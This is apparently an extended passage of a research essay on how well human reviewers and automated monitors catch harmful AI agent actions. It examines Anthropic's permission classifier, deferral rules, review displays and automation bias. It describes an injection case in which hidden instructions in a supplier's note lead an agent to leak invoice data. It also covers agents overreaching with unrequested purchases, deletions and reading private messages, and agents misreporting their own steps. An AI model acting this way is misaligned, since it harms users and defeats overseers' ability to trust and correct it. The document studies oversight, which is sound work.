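Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier and published the experiment to justify making the classifier the default. Anthropic recorded the answers, which is some protection, and the gap between 13.6% and 89% is far too large to be due to chance. But Anthropic also decided what to report, and its account is only a few paragraphs long. Willison (2026), an independent software developer, accepts in his comment on the announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, that constant prompts will not produce safe behaviour. He points out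 that the classifier still let 11% of the commands through, and he asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about defeating attacks hidden in what an agent reads.

The most serious omission is the testers' false-alarm rate. They must have answered many ordinary prompts, but Anthropic does not report how often they refused those. Without that rate, nobody can tell whether the testers failed to see the danger or were just very reluctant to refuse. Anthropic also does not report how many ordinary commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions. The classifier's false-alarm rate was 0.4% in the earlier tests, on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff.

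Signal detection theory measures sensitivity as d′, the distance between the two bell curves of suspicion in standard deviations:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. If the testers also refused 13.6% of harmless commands, d′ is 0, and they did no better than chance at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless commands, d′ is about 0.8, which is poor. If they refused only 0.2%, d′ is about 1.8, and they could tell the two apart fairly well but rarely refused a command.

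Some of the 910 approvals may also not have been mistakes if judged by their real consequences, because the testers were not working on their own projects and a destructive command in a disposable environment destroys nothing they care about. People do seem to take the environment into account. Of the practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. On the other hand, the testers knew that someone was evaluating them and may have been more careful than at home.

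Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. These users had real projects at stake, but they chose their own mode, so the two groups may have asked their agents to do different things. The grading was also done by a model. The comparison supports the ranking from the experiment but doesn't provide a miss rate for either the users or the classifier.

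Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes production systems. Its earlier post said the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who approves every action carefully. Both pieces of advice depend on the reviewer doing far better than the average tester, and the experiment gives no estimate of how many reviewers do that well.

### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

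Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recorded answers to both good and bad actions, so both error rates are available. In the study, 113 people in the United States who do not work in software each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, an airport trip and travel plans. The session took about 11 minutes, including questionnaires. Of the 18 actions the assistant proposed, 11 were necessary for what the user had asked, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls "overreach", went beyond the request. They included buying a lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

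One group of 34 people allowed or denied every action. For a second group of 44, a model allowed eight actions and left ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participants. The remaining 35 people first set four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. For each rule, they could choose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never".

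Participants who decided every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, compared with 53.9% for those who decided only ten actions and 39.6% for those who wrote rules. The rules decided little in advance, because participants chose "ask me first" for 114 of the 140. Actions under those rules came back as prompts, and participants approved two-thirds of the overreach among them. In this group, 148 overreach actions went ahead, and participants had approved 133 of them when prompted.

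The group that decided everything completed 94.1% of the necessary actions, so its false-alarm rate was about 5.9%. The second group completed 96.9%, but that figure includes the eight necessary actions that the model let through without asking. All the refusals must have been among the three necessary actions that people saw. They refused about 15 times in 132 decisions on those actions, a false-alarm rate of 11%.

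Yan is the only author, and the groups are small. The 238 overreach decisions in the first group came from 34 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If each person gives k answers and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. With seven answers each and a correlation of 0.2, the 238 decisions are equivalent to about 108 independent ones. Even without this correction, the difference of about six points between the first two groups could easily be due to chance.

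The result for the rule-writers is firmer. After adjustment, they blocked 20 points less than the group that decided everything (interval 8 to 32 points), and Yan had preregistered the design and analysis. However, because random assignment left the rule-writing group short, Yan recruited more people for that condition only, so some members were not in the original random assignment. The extra recruitment doesn't seem to have created the gap, which was 25 points in the original sample, though that sample had just 16 rule-writers.

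### How one telephone call moves the miss rate

One of the seven overreach actions was a call to the airport to confirm the user's flight. Nobody had asked for it, so by Yan's standard the right answer was to refuse. In the group that decided every action, 30 of 34 people approved the call, while no other overreach action got more than 12 approvals. The table shows what share of the overreach prompts people approved, with and without the call.

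| Group | All seven actions | Without the airport call |
|---|---|---|
| Decided every action | 96 of 238 (40%) | 66 of 204 (32%) |
| Decided ten actions | 142 of 308 (46%) | 105 of 264 (40%) |
| Wrote rules first | 133 of 199 (67%) | 102 of 168 (61%) |

(The rule-writers' total is smaller because they saw a prompt only where their rules called for one.)

One debatable item out of seven changes the first group's miss rate by eight points. The order of the groups stays the same, which suggests that comparisons between designs are more reliable than the rates themselves when every group judges the same items. But a deferral rule depends on the rate itself, so its limits are uncertain too.

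We can't conclude that 32% is the true figure. Dropping the call because most people approved it grades the reviewers by their own answers. The reason for dropping it has to come from a standard that someone could have written down beforehand, such as counting an action as bad only if it costs money, destroys something or exposes private information. Under that standard the call might be acceptable, but the lounge pass, the timesheet and the bank transactions would still be bad.

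People's own wishes are another possible standard, and Yan collected some evidence on those. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle eight kinds of action. The rule-writers later saw 56 overreach prompts about kinds of action for which they had answered "never", and they approved 24 of them (43%). Some may have had good reasons to reconsider once they saw the particular case, but a strict definition of the task can't fully explain the approvals, since many also contradicted what the person had said a few minutes earlier.

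### What could explain 13.6% against 59.6%

Non-developers in Yan's online simulation caught more than four times the share of bad actions that paid testers caught in Anthropic's coding environment. The gap is unlikely to come from subtler dangers in Anthropic's experiment, because the testers seem to have had the easier items. Anthropic calls its commands "clearly dangerous", while some of Yan's seven actions are things a helpful assistant might do.

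Attention is a more promising explanation. Yan's participants only had to judge the assistant's actions, and the instructions told them to supervise it as they would a new assistant. The testers had joined a coding study, so the prompts may have felt like interruptions. The wording also differed. "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass" states the action and the price in plain English, but a shell command takes more work to understand, and testers in a hurry may not have tried to work out what it did.

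Bad actions were also far more common in Yan's simulation, at seven in 18. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one planted command, in some cases after dozens of harmless prompts, so they had little reason to expect it. Long sessions alone can't explain the gap, because testers caught only about 17% of the planted commands even early in a session.

Alternatively, the two groups may have been equally good at recognising bad actions but differed in how readily they refused. The group that decided every action in Yan's study had a catch rate of 59.6% and a false-alarm rate of 5.9%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8. Anthropic's testers would have the same d′ if they refused about 0.2% of harmless commands. If they refused 3%, they were much worse at telling harmful commands from harmless ones. Both calculations are rough because they pool people and items that surely differ. Reviewers who cannot see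 the danger need a clearer prompt or more information, while those who see it and approve anyway need a reason to refuse.

The two studies cannot show which of these explanations is right. They differ in people, task, wording, frequency of bad actions, session length and standard of correctness, and only one has a false-alarm rate. An experiment could settle the question by randomly assigning people to see the same commands either raw or in plain language, with one planted dangerous command or several, and with or without other work to do. It would also pair each dangerous command with a similar harmless one and report how often people refused the harmless one.

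## Deciding how much of the trajectory to show

Anthropic's 1,053 testers judged commands that Anthropic calls clearly dangerous, so a careful reader needed little else to refuse them. But many harmful actions look ordinary on their own. Practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study find the same permission acceptable or unacceptable depending on its scope, the task and the environment. A prompt that shows a single command may include none of this information.

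### One push with several possible histories

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a rounding error in an online shop's price calculation and upload the fix. The agent works through five steps:

1. It reads the bug report and the code that calculates prices.
2. It opens a file of prices to find realistic test data.
3. It copies ten rows from that file into a new test.
4. It runs the tests, which pass, and saves the change as "Fix rounding error".
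5. It asks to run `git push origin main`.

A push uploads saved changes to another copy of the project, called a repository, and `origin` is a nickname for that repository's address. The command shows neither the address nor the changes. If the agent opened a file of made-up sample prices in step 2, the push is harmless. If it opened the confidential prices that the shop has agreed with its suppliers, the push leaks them if `origin` is public, but is routine if `origin` is the private repository where everyone on the team can already see them.

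Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, call a violation cumulative if a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a forbidden recipient, is visible in the request itself. In their example of a cumulative violation, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. An attacker's instructions, hidden in a supplier's note, lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so a reviewer who sees only that request cannot tell that it breaks the user's rule.

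Reviewers can't make up for missing information by being careful. If two trajectories look the same to a reviewer, but one action should be blocked and the other approved, the reviewer will block both at the same rate, however suspicious they are. Their catch rate on these actions therefore equals their false-alarm rate, so deferring the actions has no benefit.

If b(s) is the share of actions behind s that are bad, the lowest error rate any reviewer can reach is

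E[ min( b(s), 1 − b(s) ) ]

where E is the average over everything reviewers see. Take 100 pushes, of which 20 go to a public repository, 15 contain confidential prices and 3 do both. With the costs used earlier (100 for a harmful action and 5 for blocking a good one), an ideal reviewer would do as follows.

| The reviewer sees | Best policy | Leaks missed | Good pushes refused | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
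| The command | Approve everything | 3 | 0 | 300 |
| The command and the destination | Refuse every public push | 0 | 17 | 85 |
| The command, the destination and the source of the data | Refuse the three leaks | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Showing reviewers more of the trajectory can make their judgments worse, because they have to find the relevant line and may stop looking before they reach it. An ideal reviewer wouldn't have this problem, since they could ignore whatever doesn't matter.

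### Agent actions judged with more and less context

Hossain and colleagues tested this on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about an agent's requests involving email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Each person judged six unsafe requests and six harmless ones using one of four displays, with 20 people per display. The first group saw a short description of the action. The second also saw its exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third saw all of this plus the user's original restriction and a full log of the agent's steps. The fourth had the same facts as the third, but their display linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and the agent would send it to the auditor.

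| Display | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 s |
| Restriction and full log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 s |

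The miss rate fell by more than half from the first display to the last, but people also refused more of the harmless requests. On the bell-curve assumption, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.8, so the last group was better at telling unsafe requests from harmless ones. Part of the drop in misses came from a greater readiness to refuse. If the first group had refused harmless requests as often as the last group did, it would have caught about 57% of the unsafe ones instead of 45%, which is still below the last group's 76%.

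With the costs used earlier, deferral is the best choice when the chance of harm is between 1.4% and 7.4% if the reviewer sees the short description, and between 1.5% and 13.6% if the reviewer sees the organised display. The second range already includes a doubled review cost, because reviews with the organised display take twice as long. The organised display therefore mainly affects riskier actions, which the agent could now send to a person instead of blocking.

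Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Assuming a correlation of 0.2 between answers from the same person, the gap of 22.5 points between the short description and the full log has a rough interval of 5 to 40 points. The further gain from organising the facts is less certain. After adjustment, it was 7.9 points fewer unsafe approvals, with an interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with both the full log and the organised display.

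The volunteers were unpaid, the study was not preregistered, and half of all requests were unsafe, unlike in any real queue. People may therefore miss a larger share of unsafe requests in everyday use than they did in the study. The ranking of the displays is more likely to hold, at least for the first three.

Automated judges also tend to do better with context. *iOSWorld* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, compared a language model that judged each screenshot separately with one that saw the whole trajectory. The first credited the agent with meeting 188 criteria that human graders judged unmet, and the second with 79. Part of the gap arose because the first judge counted a criterion as met if even one screenshot seemed to satisfy it.

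Anthropic strengthened Claude Code's classifier mainly by giving it more context, including whether a repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work. The classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks created by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then fell from 12% to 7%. The same change also added new rules on handling data, so the extra context may not account for the whole drop.

### Online comments with and without the conversation

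People who label abusive comments face a similar problem, because "Great argument!" can be sincere or sarcastic. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave the same 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two separate groups of workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The label changed for 13 comments (5.2%). With context, nine of these went from non-toxic to toxic and four went from toxic to non-toxic.

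Only 16 of the comments were labeled toxic in context, and the group without context missed nine of them. If the labels given in context are right, the group without context had a miss rate of 56% and a false-alarm rate of just 1.7%. The interval on that miss rate is wide, from 33% to 77%. Each group also gave only three judgments per comment, so a few labels would probably have changed even if both groups had seen the same thing. Still, context that changes few labels overall can matter a great deal for the rare bad items.

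More context did not always help. In preliminary trials, Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed workers all the earlier comments in the discussion, and the workers tended to ignore the context completely. To make them read the previous comment, the researchers added a question asking whether it was less toxic, more toxic or equally toxic.

*Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations* (2021) found very few controlled experiments of this kind. The largest set of labels comes from *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021), which covers 10,000 posts judged with and without the previous post. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) later used these data to compare people with language models. People who saw the previous post were 3.36 times as likely to call a reply toxic when that post was toxic as when it wasn't. For people who didn't see it, the figure was 2.48.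 In three language models, seeing the previous post weakened this link instead. An operator who uses a language model to work out what context human reviewers need could therefore get the wrong answer.

### What people miss in a full record

The simplest remedy for missing context is to show reviewers the whole trajectory, but reviewing it takes a lot of time. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), human reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory of an industrial agent. Anthropic says that developers get permission prompts for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. At ten minutes each, 50 decisions would take more than eight hours.

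People also miss errors in records they do read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

In the first study, participants worked with the agent on three set tasks and could read a full record of its steps, with screenshots. They found the record long and repetitive, and they missed small errors. Ten of the 12 completed attempts to compare the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and guessed it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant believed a log entry that listed three items as added to a food order, although the basket contained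 only two. The agent's own description of its steps can be wrong, so even a careful reader may not find the error there.

The second study tested three kinds of summary of finished tasks, and participants could still consult the full record. They recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary was used for different tasks, so the tasks could explain some of the differences between these rates. Several participants accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little except the process.

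For the third study, the researchers built the list of requirements and assumptions into the full record and linked each entry to the relevant step. Every participant judged four finished tasks with the original display and four with the new one, and two of the four were wrong in each set. The paper reports the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

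| Measure | Original display | New display | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time, when people found the error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 |
| Confidence from 1 to 7, when they missed the error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The gain in accuracy was two more correct judgments out of 48. By calculation from the published averages, people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so both extra correct judgments came from accepting right answers. The time saving is uncertain because its interval, −1.54 to 0.12, includes zero. The interval for confidence starts just above zero, at 0.01.

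The display's green check marks may have caused some of the extra confidence. The researchers prepared the notes by hand but followed the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a check mark.

Dissanayake and colleagues hid nothing from their participants, who could read the requirements and the agent's code, run the code on any input and question the agent. The participants still failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects, usually with high confidence.

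In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than the compulsory automatic check. In 23 of these the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again. In 40 cases they tested something specific to the task, and 35 of those tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of the 35 they saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds on a member's bill instead of subtracting them. Testing a charge with an equal refund would reveal the mistake, because the balance should be zero, but testing a cancelled charge would not.

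Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time went on repairs, so making everyone wait ten minutes would not necessarily help. Knowing what to test may matter more. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) said they used test results as a guarantee that code was correct, but that guarantee fails whenever the tests don't cover the defect.

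A visible failure may briefly make people more careful. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the previous task had failed its automatic check, but 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the evidence is weak. Over the whole session, people caught about 39% of silent defects before they had seen a visible failure and 40% afterwards.

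In both studies, people judged finished work. Someone who approves a pending action can't inspect its result and usually has less time. They also have to judge whether the action should happen, which is a different question from whether the agent did it well, since an agent can carry out a leak flawlessly. These studies therefore can't provide a miss rate for a deferral rule, but they do show that people with access to the whole record can still miss the fact that matters.

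### Plans and single commands

Showing the plan is another way to give people context. Claude Code can present a plan for approval before it starts work, and Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users look at plans more closely.

People may judge plans better than commands, but the two percentages don't show that. A reviewer who catches 75% of bad proposals and refuses 2.5% of good ones, for both plans and commands, would refuse 39% of plans if half of them needed changes and 3% of commands if 0.7% of them were bad.

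Rejecting half of plans can be reasonable, since people may reject a harmless plan because they want a different approach or have remembered another requirement. Dhanorkar and colleagues treat planning with the agent as a separate form of oversight from watching it work or reviewing the result, and developers use it to shape the task in advance. To compare how well people judge plans and commands, an assessor would need to put the same dangerous step in a plan and in a command, and include harmless versions of both.

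A plan also can't include facts that nobody knows yet. "Fix the rounding error, test it and push" is a good plan for the online shop, but the danger arises in step 2, when the agent picks a file that the plan didn't mention. Reviewing the plan could prevent the leak only if the user thought to rule out confidential data or public repositories and something then checked the push against that rule.

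### What to put in front of the reviewer

Usually only a few earlier steps matter. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 trajectories of web agents and found that people needed, on average, about 3 of the 12 steps to verify the agent's answer. Their system picks out the relevant pages and keeps details such as search filters. In a study with 14 people, it reduced time and effort on the tasks they completed correctly. However, it left out 13.7% of the pages that mattered. It also selects pages that support an answer, so it may omit a step that makes an action harmful but has nothing to do with the answer.

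For the push, a prompt could read:

> You asked: "Fix the rounding error and push it."
> The agent needs your approval to upload one change to a **public** repository.
> The change includes ten rows the agent copied from `supplier-prices.csv` in step 3.

This display follows the design by Hossain and colleagues, which quotes the user's request, gives the exact action and states its combined effect. Their experiment gives fairly good support for including these facts and weaker support for arranging them this way. The display leaves the decision to the reviewer, because showing the system's recommendation has its own effects. It also links each statement to the steps behind it, so a reviewer with doubts can check the record without reading all of it.

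The facts shown to the reviewer should come from a log of the commands that actually ran and the files they touched, because the agent's own description may repeat its mistake. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that tracks which files each new file came from. In tests it detected 69 of 80 cumulative violations, but only 48 when they removed the links between files. When a monitor can establish that an action breaks the user's restriction, the agent can often block it without asking anyone. A reviewer is more useful when the monitor lacks a fact, provided the prompt marks what is missing, for instance with "destination unknown".

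A summary can also hide violations that the monitor missed. In the experiment, every summary was correct, and people refused 58 of 80 cumulative violations, compared with 51 of 80 when they had the plain log. Suppose a real monitor finds 69 of 80 violations and reviewers approve everything it misses. They would then catch about 63% of the violations, compared with 64% with the log. This worst case combines two different sets of tasks, but it suggests that a fairly small error rate could cancel the summary's benefit. Hossain and colleagues have not tested how people respond to a wrong or incomplete summary, and they call that a necessary next study.

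## Measuring accuracy on the cases that are actually deferred

In the studies of displays and summaries, researchers chose which actions people judged. When an agent is in use, people judge the actions that meet its deferral rule, which are usually the ones the agent is unsure about. A reviewer's average error rate can greatly underestimate their error rate on those actions.

If a reviewer misjudges 2% of easy actions and 30% of hard ones, and an agent's proposals are 90% easy and 10% hard, the reviewer's error rate across all proposals is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30%, or 4.8%. If the deferral rule selects only the hard actions, the reviewer will be wrong on 30% of what they see, even though their error rate on each kind of action hasn't changed.

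To put this generally, let e be 1 if the reviewer would misjudge an action and 0 otherwise. Let r be 1 if the rule defers the action and 0 otherwise, and let d be the share of actions it defers. The error rate on the deferred set is E[e·r]/d. The covariance of e and r, which measures how far errors and deferrals fall on the same actions, is E[e·r] − E[e]·d. Combining the two gives

error on the deferred set = average error + Cov(e, r)/d

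In the example, E[e·r] is 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.03, so the covariance is 0.03 − 0.048 × 0.1 = 0.0252. Dividing by d = 0.1 gives 0.252, and adding the average error rate of 0.048 gives 0.30. The correlation between error and deferral is only about 0.39, but the error rate on deferred actions is about six times the average because the rule defers just a tenth of actions.

Most rules separate easy actions from hard ones less cleanly. If half of the deferred actions were hard and half easy, the reviewer would be wrong on 16% of them. The identity also holds for each kind of error separately. For the miss rate, the average and the covariance should cover only the actions that ought to be refused, and d is the share of those actions that the rule defers.

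### When people and systems find the same cases hard

The covariance is positive when the actions that make the agent unsure also tend to mislead people. A long script with meaningless variable names may well do both. But an agent can also be unsure about something its user knows immediately, such as whether the user wants the 8:10 train or the 8:40. If an agent asked only about things like this, the covariance would be negative, and its reviewer would judge deferred actions more accurately than its actions overall.

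Some rules defer every action in a category, such as deletions, regardless of how uncertain the agent is. The covariance then depends on whether people find deletions harder to judge than other actions.

People and agents can fail on the same actions without influencing each other. Suppose the agent in the example is wrong on 1% of easy actions and 40% of hard ones, or 4.9% overall, and that its errors are unrelated to the reviewer's within each group. Both are then wrong on 1.2% of actions, because both do badly on the hard ones. That is five times the rate of about 0.24% expected if their errors were unrelated across the whole set. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) traces this point to software engineering in the 1980s. In a 1986 experiment, 27 independently written versions of a program each went through a million tests, and they failed together much more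 often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

Deferral can still reduce errors when the covariance is positive, because the reviewer may be wrong less often than the agent. But if the agent is wrong on 20% of hard actions, someone who used the reviewer's average error rate of 4.8% would expect deferring 100 of them to prevent about 15 errors, when it would actually add 10. A covariance of zero doesn't show that a deferral rule is good, since a rule that defers at random also has a covariance of zero.

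### How far human and model errors coincide

The largest recent comparison, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), includes some agent actions. It covers 35,613 judgements by 416 paid raters on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan is unsafe, whether a model is being deceptive and whether a statement is true. It compares the most common answer of three raters with the answers of two models, Anthropic's Sonnet and Google's Gemini. People were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%. The paper's figures for Sonnet imply the following split.

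| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The human and the model were both wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were unrelated. Shi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60, so a person adds more independent information than a second model does.

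A hypothetical rule that deferred exactly the questions Sonnet gets wrong would send people questions that they get wrong 63% of the time, compared with 37.5% on average. It would still raise total accuracy to 78%, because Sonnet is wrong on all of those questions. Real rules did much worse. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing, and even the best rule for each was on average 0.3 points less accurate than the person or the model alone, whichever was better. One reason is that the models' confidence only weakly predicted their errors. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one about 73% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

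These error rates are not typical of everyday work, because Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which their screening model scored below 70%. The correlation may differ on easier material.

Medical studies also find that human and model errors partly overlap. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller and colleagues found that when a language model failed to list the right diagnosis at all, an individual physician still listed it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. That is close to the 37% of Sonnet's errors that Shi and colleagues' raters got right, though the tasks have little in common. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misdiagnosed only four of 40 cases, and most of the senior physicians were also wrong on each of those four. Most of the senior physicians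 were wrong on 17 of the 40 cases, so if their errors were unrelated to the model's, all four of the model's errors would fall among those 17 about 3% of the time.

On everyday reasoning, a model may resemble people about as closely as people resemble each other. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports this for Gemma 4 12B, a small open model from Google, in 15 of 22 combinations of question type and prompt format. A rule that defers questions when such a model is uncertain would probably select many that confuse people too.

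### Accuracy on a deferred set

The overlap between people's errors and the agent's is only a proxy for people's accuracy on deferred cases, because a rule defers doubtful cases, and the agent is right about many of those. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured accuracy on the deferred cases directly. Their system at Google DeepMind checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini for factual accuracy. It judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that agreed with the most common one. The rule deferred the 280 sentences with a confidence of 0.62 or less. People recruited online had rated all 1,918 sentences without help, so their accuracy is known on the deferred sentences and on the rest.

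| | All 1,918 sentences | 280 deferred | 1,638 not deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority vote) | 80.6% | 71.3% | about 82% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% | about 92% |

(The last column follows from the other two.)

People's error rate was 28.7% on the deferred sentences and 19.4% overall. Deferral still helped, because the AI's accuracy fell much further than theirs on those sentences. The combined accuracy was 89.3%, which was 1.6 points higher than the AI's alone. Estimating the gain from people's overall error rate would have given 2.9 points. Even the 1.6 points may be slightly overstated, since Jain and colleagues picked a cut-off that gave one of the best results on the same sentences they used to measure the gain.

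The figures also come from a majority vote, whereas most agents defer to one person. Individual raters averaged 75.1% on the full set, 5.5 points below the majority vote.

### Telling reviewers that a case was deferred

The identity leaves out any effect of the deferral message itself, and that effect was significant in the wildlife experiment in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. In this early direct study of human accuracy on deferred cases, Bondi, Koster and colleagues asked people whether an animal was present in images from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A set of models classified the easy images and deferred about 1% of the total.

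Volunteers who had labelled the original images were individually right about 96% of the time. The experiment gave 80 deferred images to 198 people recruited online. With no message about the AI, they were right 58.4% of the time, not far above the 50% they could get by guessing. The selection of deferred images explains much of this drop, but perhaps not all of it, because the participants were not the original volunteers and the researchers chose images so that the model was wrong on half of them, compared with 42% of all deferred images.

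Each participant saw 20 images under each of four conditions: with or without a note that the model had deferred, and with or without its prediction.

| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Told that the model deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |
| Not told | 58.4% | about 56% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published averages. Overall, telling people about the deferral raised their accuracy from 57.4% to 60.4%, and showing them the prediction lowered it from 60.2% to 57.8%. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the deferral as a sign that the image was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent, which might have helped to test this.

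The harm from showing the prediction depends on how often it is wrong. Without the deferral note, a correct prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. These effects would cancel out if the model were right on 63% of the deferred images. It was right on 50% of the images in the experiment and 58% of all the images it deferred, so the loss would probably have been smaller in actual use. Bondi and colleagues expect the specific results will not hold across datasets, uses and levels of expertise.

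The deferral message had a less welcome effect in a medical setting. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues studied 259 clinicians from nine US states who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. The condition has three common causes, each with its own treatment, and a patient may have any combination of them. Each clinician first judged three cases alone, then six with an AI that scored each cause. In three of those six, at least one of the AI's predictions was marked for withholding because it was likely wrong. The study randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all the scores and 134 to see the words "the model **defers** to you" in place of the marked ones. About 89% of the withheld predictions were wrong.

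The table gives the results for the treatment decisions where the AI's prediction was likely to be wrong.

| | Accuracy | Needed treatment not given | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions recovered some of the lost accuracy and returned unneeded treatments to the level without AI, but missed treatments stayed 11 points above that baseline. Diagnoses followed the same pattern. Under the bell-curve assumption, d′ was about 0.75 without AI and 0.43 with the prediction withheld. Greater reluctance to treat can't alone explain this result, because it would also have reduced unneeded treatments.

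Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, even though everyone in that group had to confirm beforehand that it was not. Alternatively, the causes for which the AI still showed a score may have come to mind more easily. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference.

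The design has two weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness may account for some of the change. The researchers also decided what to withhold by using the known diagnoses, which no working system would have. Still, an agent's prompt could produce a similar effect if it described two risks and left the third to the reviewer. The previous section recommended marking a missing fact, for instance with "destination unknown". Jabbour and colleagues' results are a reason to test whether reviewers who see that label look for the destination or just assume it is fine.

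### Automation bias

The drop from 62% to 50% when clinicians saw wrong predictions is an example of automation bias, the tendency to go along with a system's output even when it is wrong. Training doesn't reliably prevent it. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial in which physicians had 20 hours of training on AI and still lost 14 to 18 points of accuracy when a language model gave them incorrect recommendations.

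Automation bias matters for deferral because it leads people to make the same errors as the system, even if average accuracy hardly changes. Shi and colleagues gave raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, in random order and each with a short justification. The raters' overall accuracy went from 62.5% to 61.7%. Their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the questions Sonnet got wrong by itself and rose by 7.3 points on the others. Overall accuracy alone would not have shown that raters did almost 50% worse on the questions where they needed to correct the model. Shi and colleagues did not design this as a causal test, so differences between the groups of raters may have contributed.

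People can't be swayed by a conclusion they haven't seen. Jain and colleagues found that raters relied on the AI too much when they were shown its explanation, verdict and confidence. Showing only the search results and quotations it had found worked better, raising the combined system's accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%, but this advantage disappeared as raters gained practice. Amoei and colleagues propose that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the model's.

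This is difficult when people are approving an agent's actions. When an agent asks to run a command, the command is its recommendation, and nobody can approve it without seeing it. Automation bias would therefore mostly add misses, since going along with the agent means approving. An agent can avoid this problem by asking about a fact instead of an action. For example, Waymo's question in Austin could leave out what the car believed about the bus's signals. The answer was still wrong, so neutral wording doesn't guarantee an accurate judgment.

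### From images and diagnoses to agent actions

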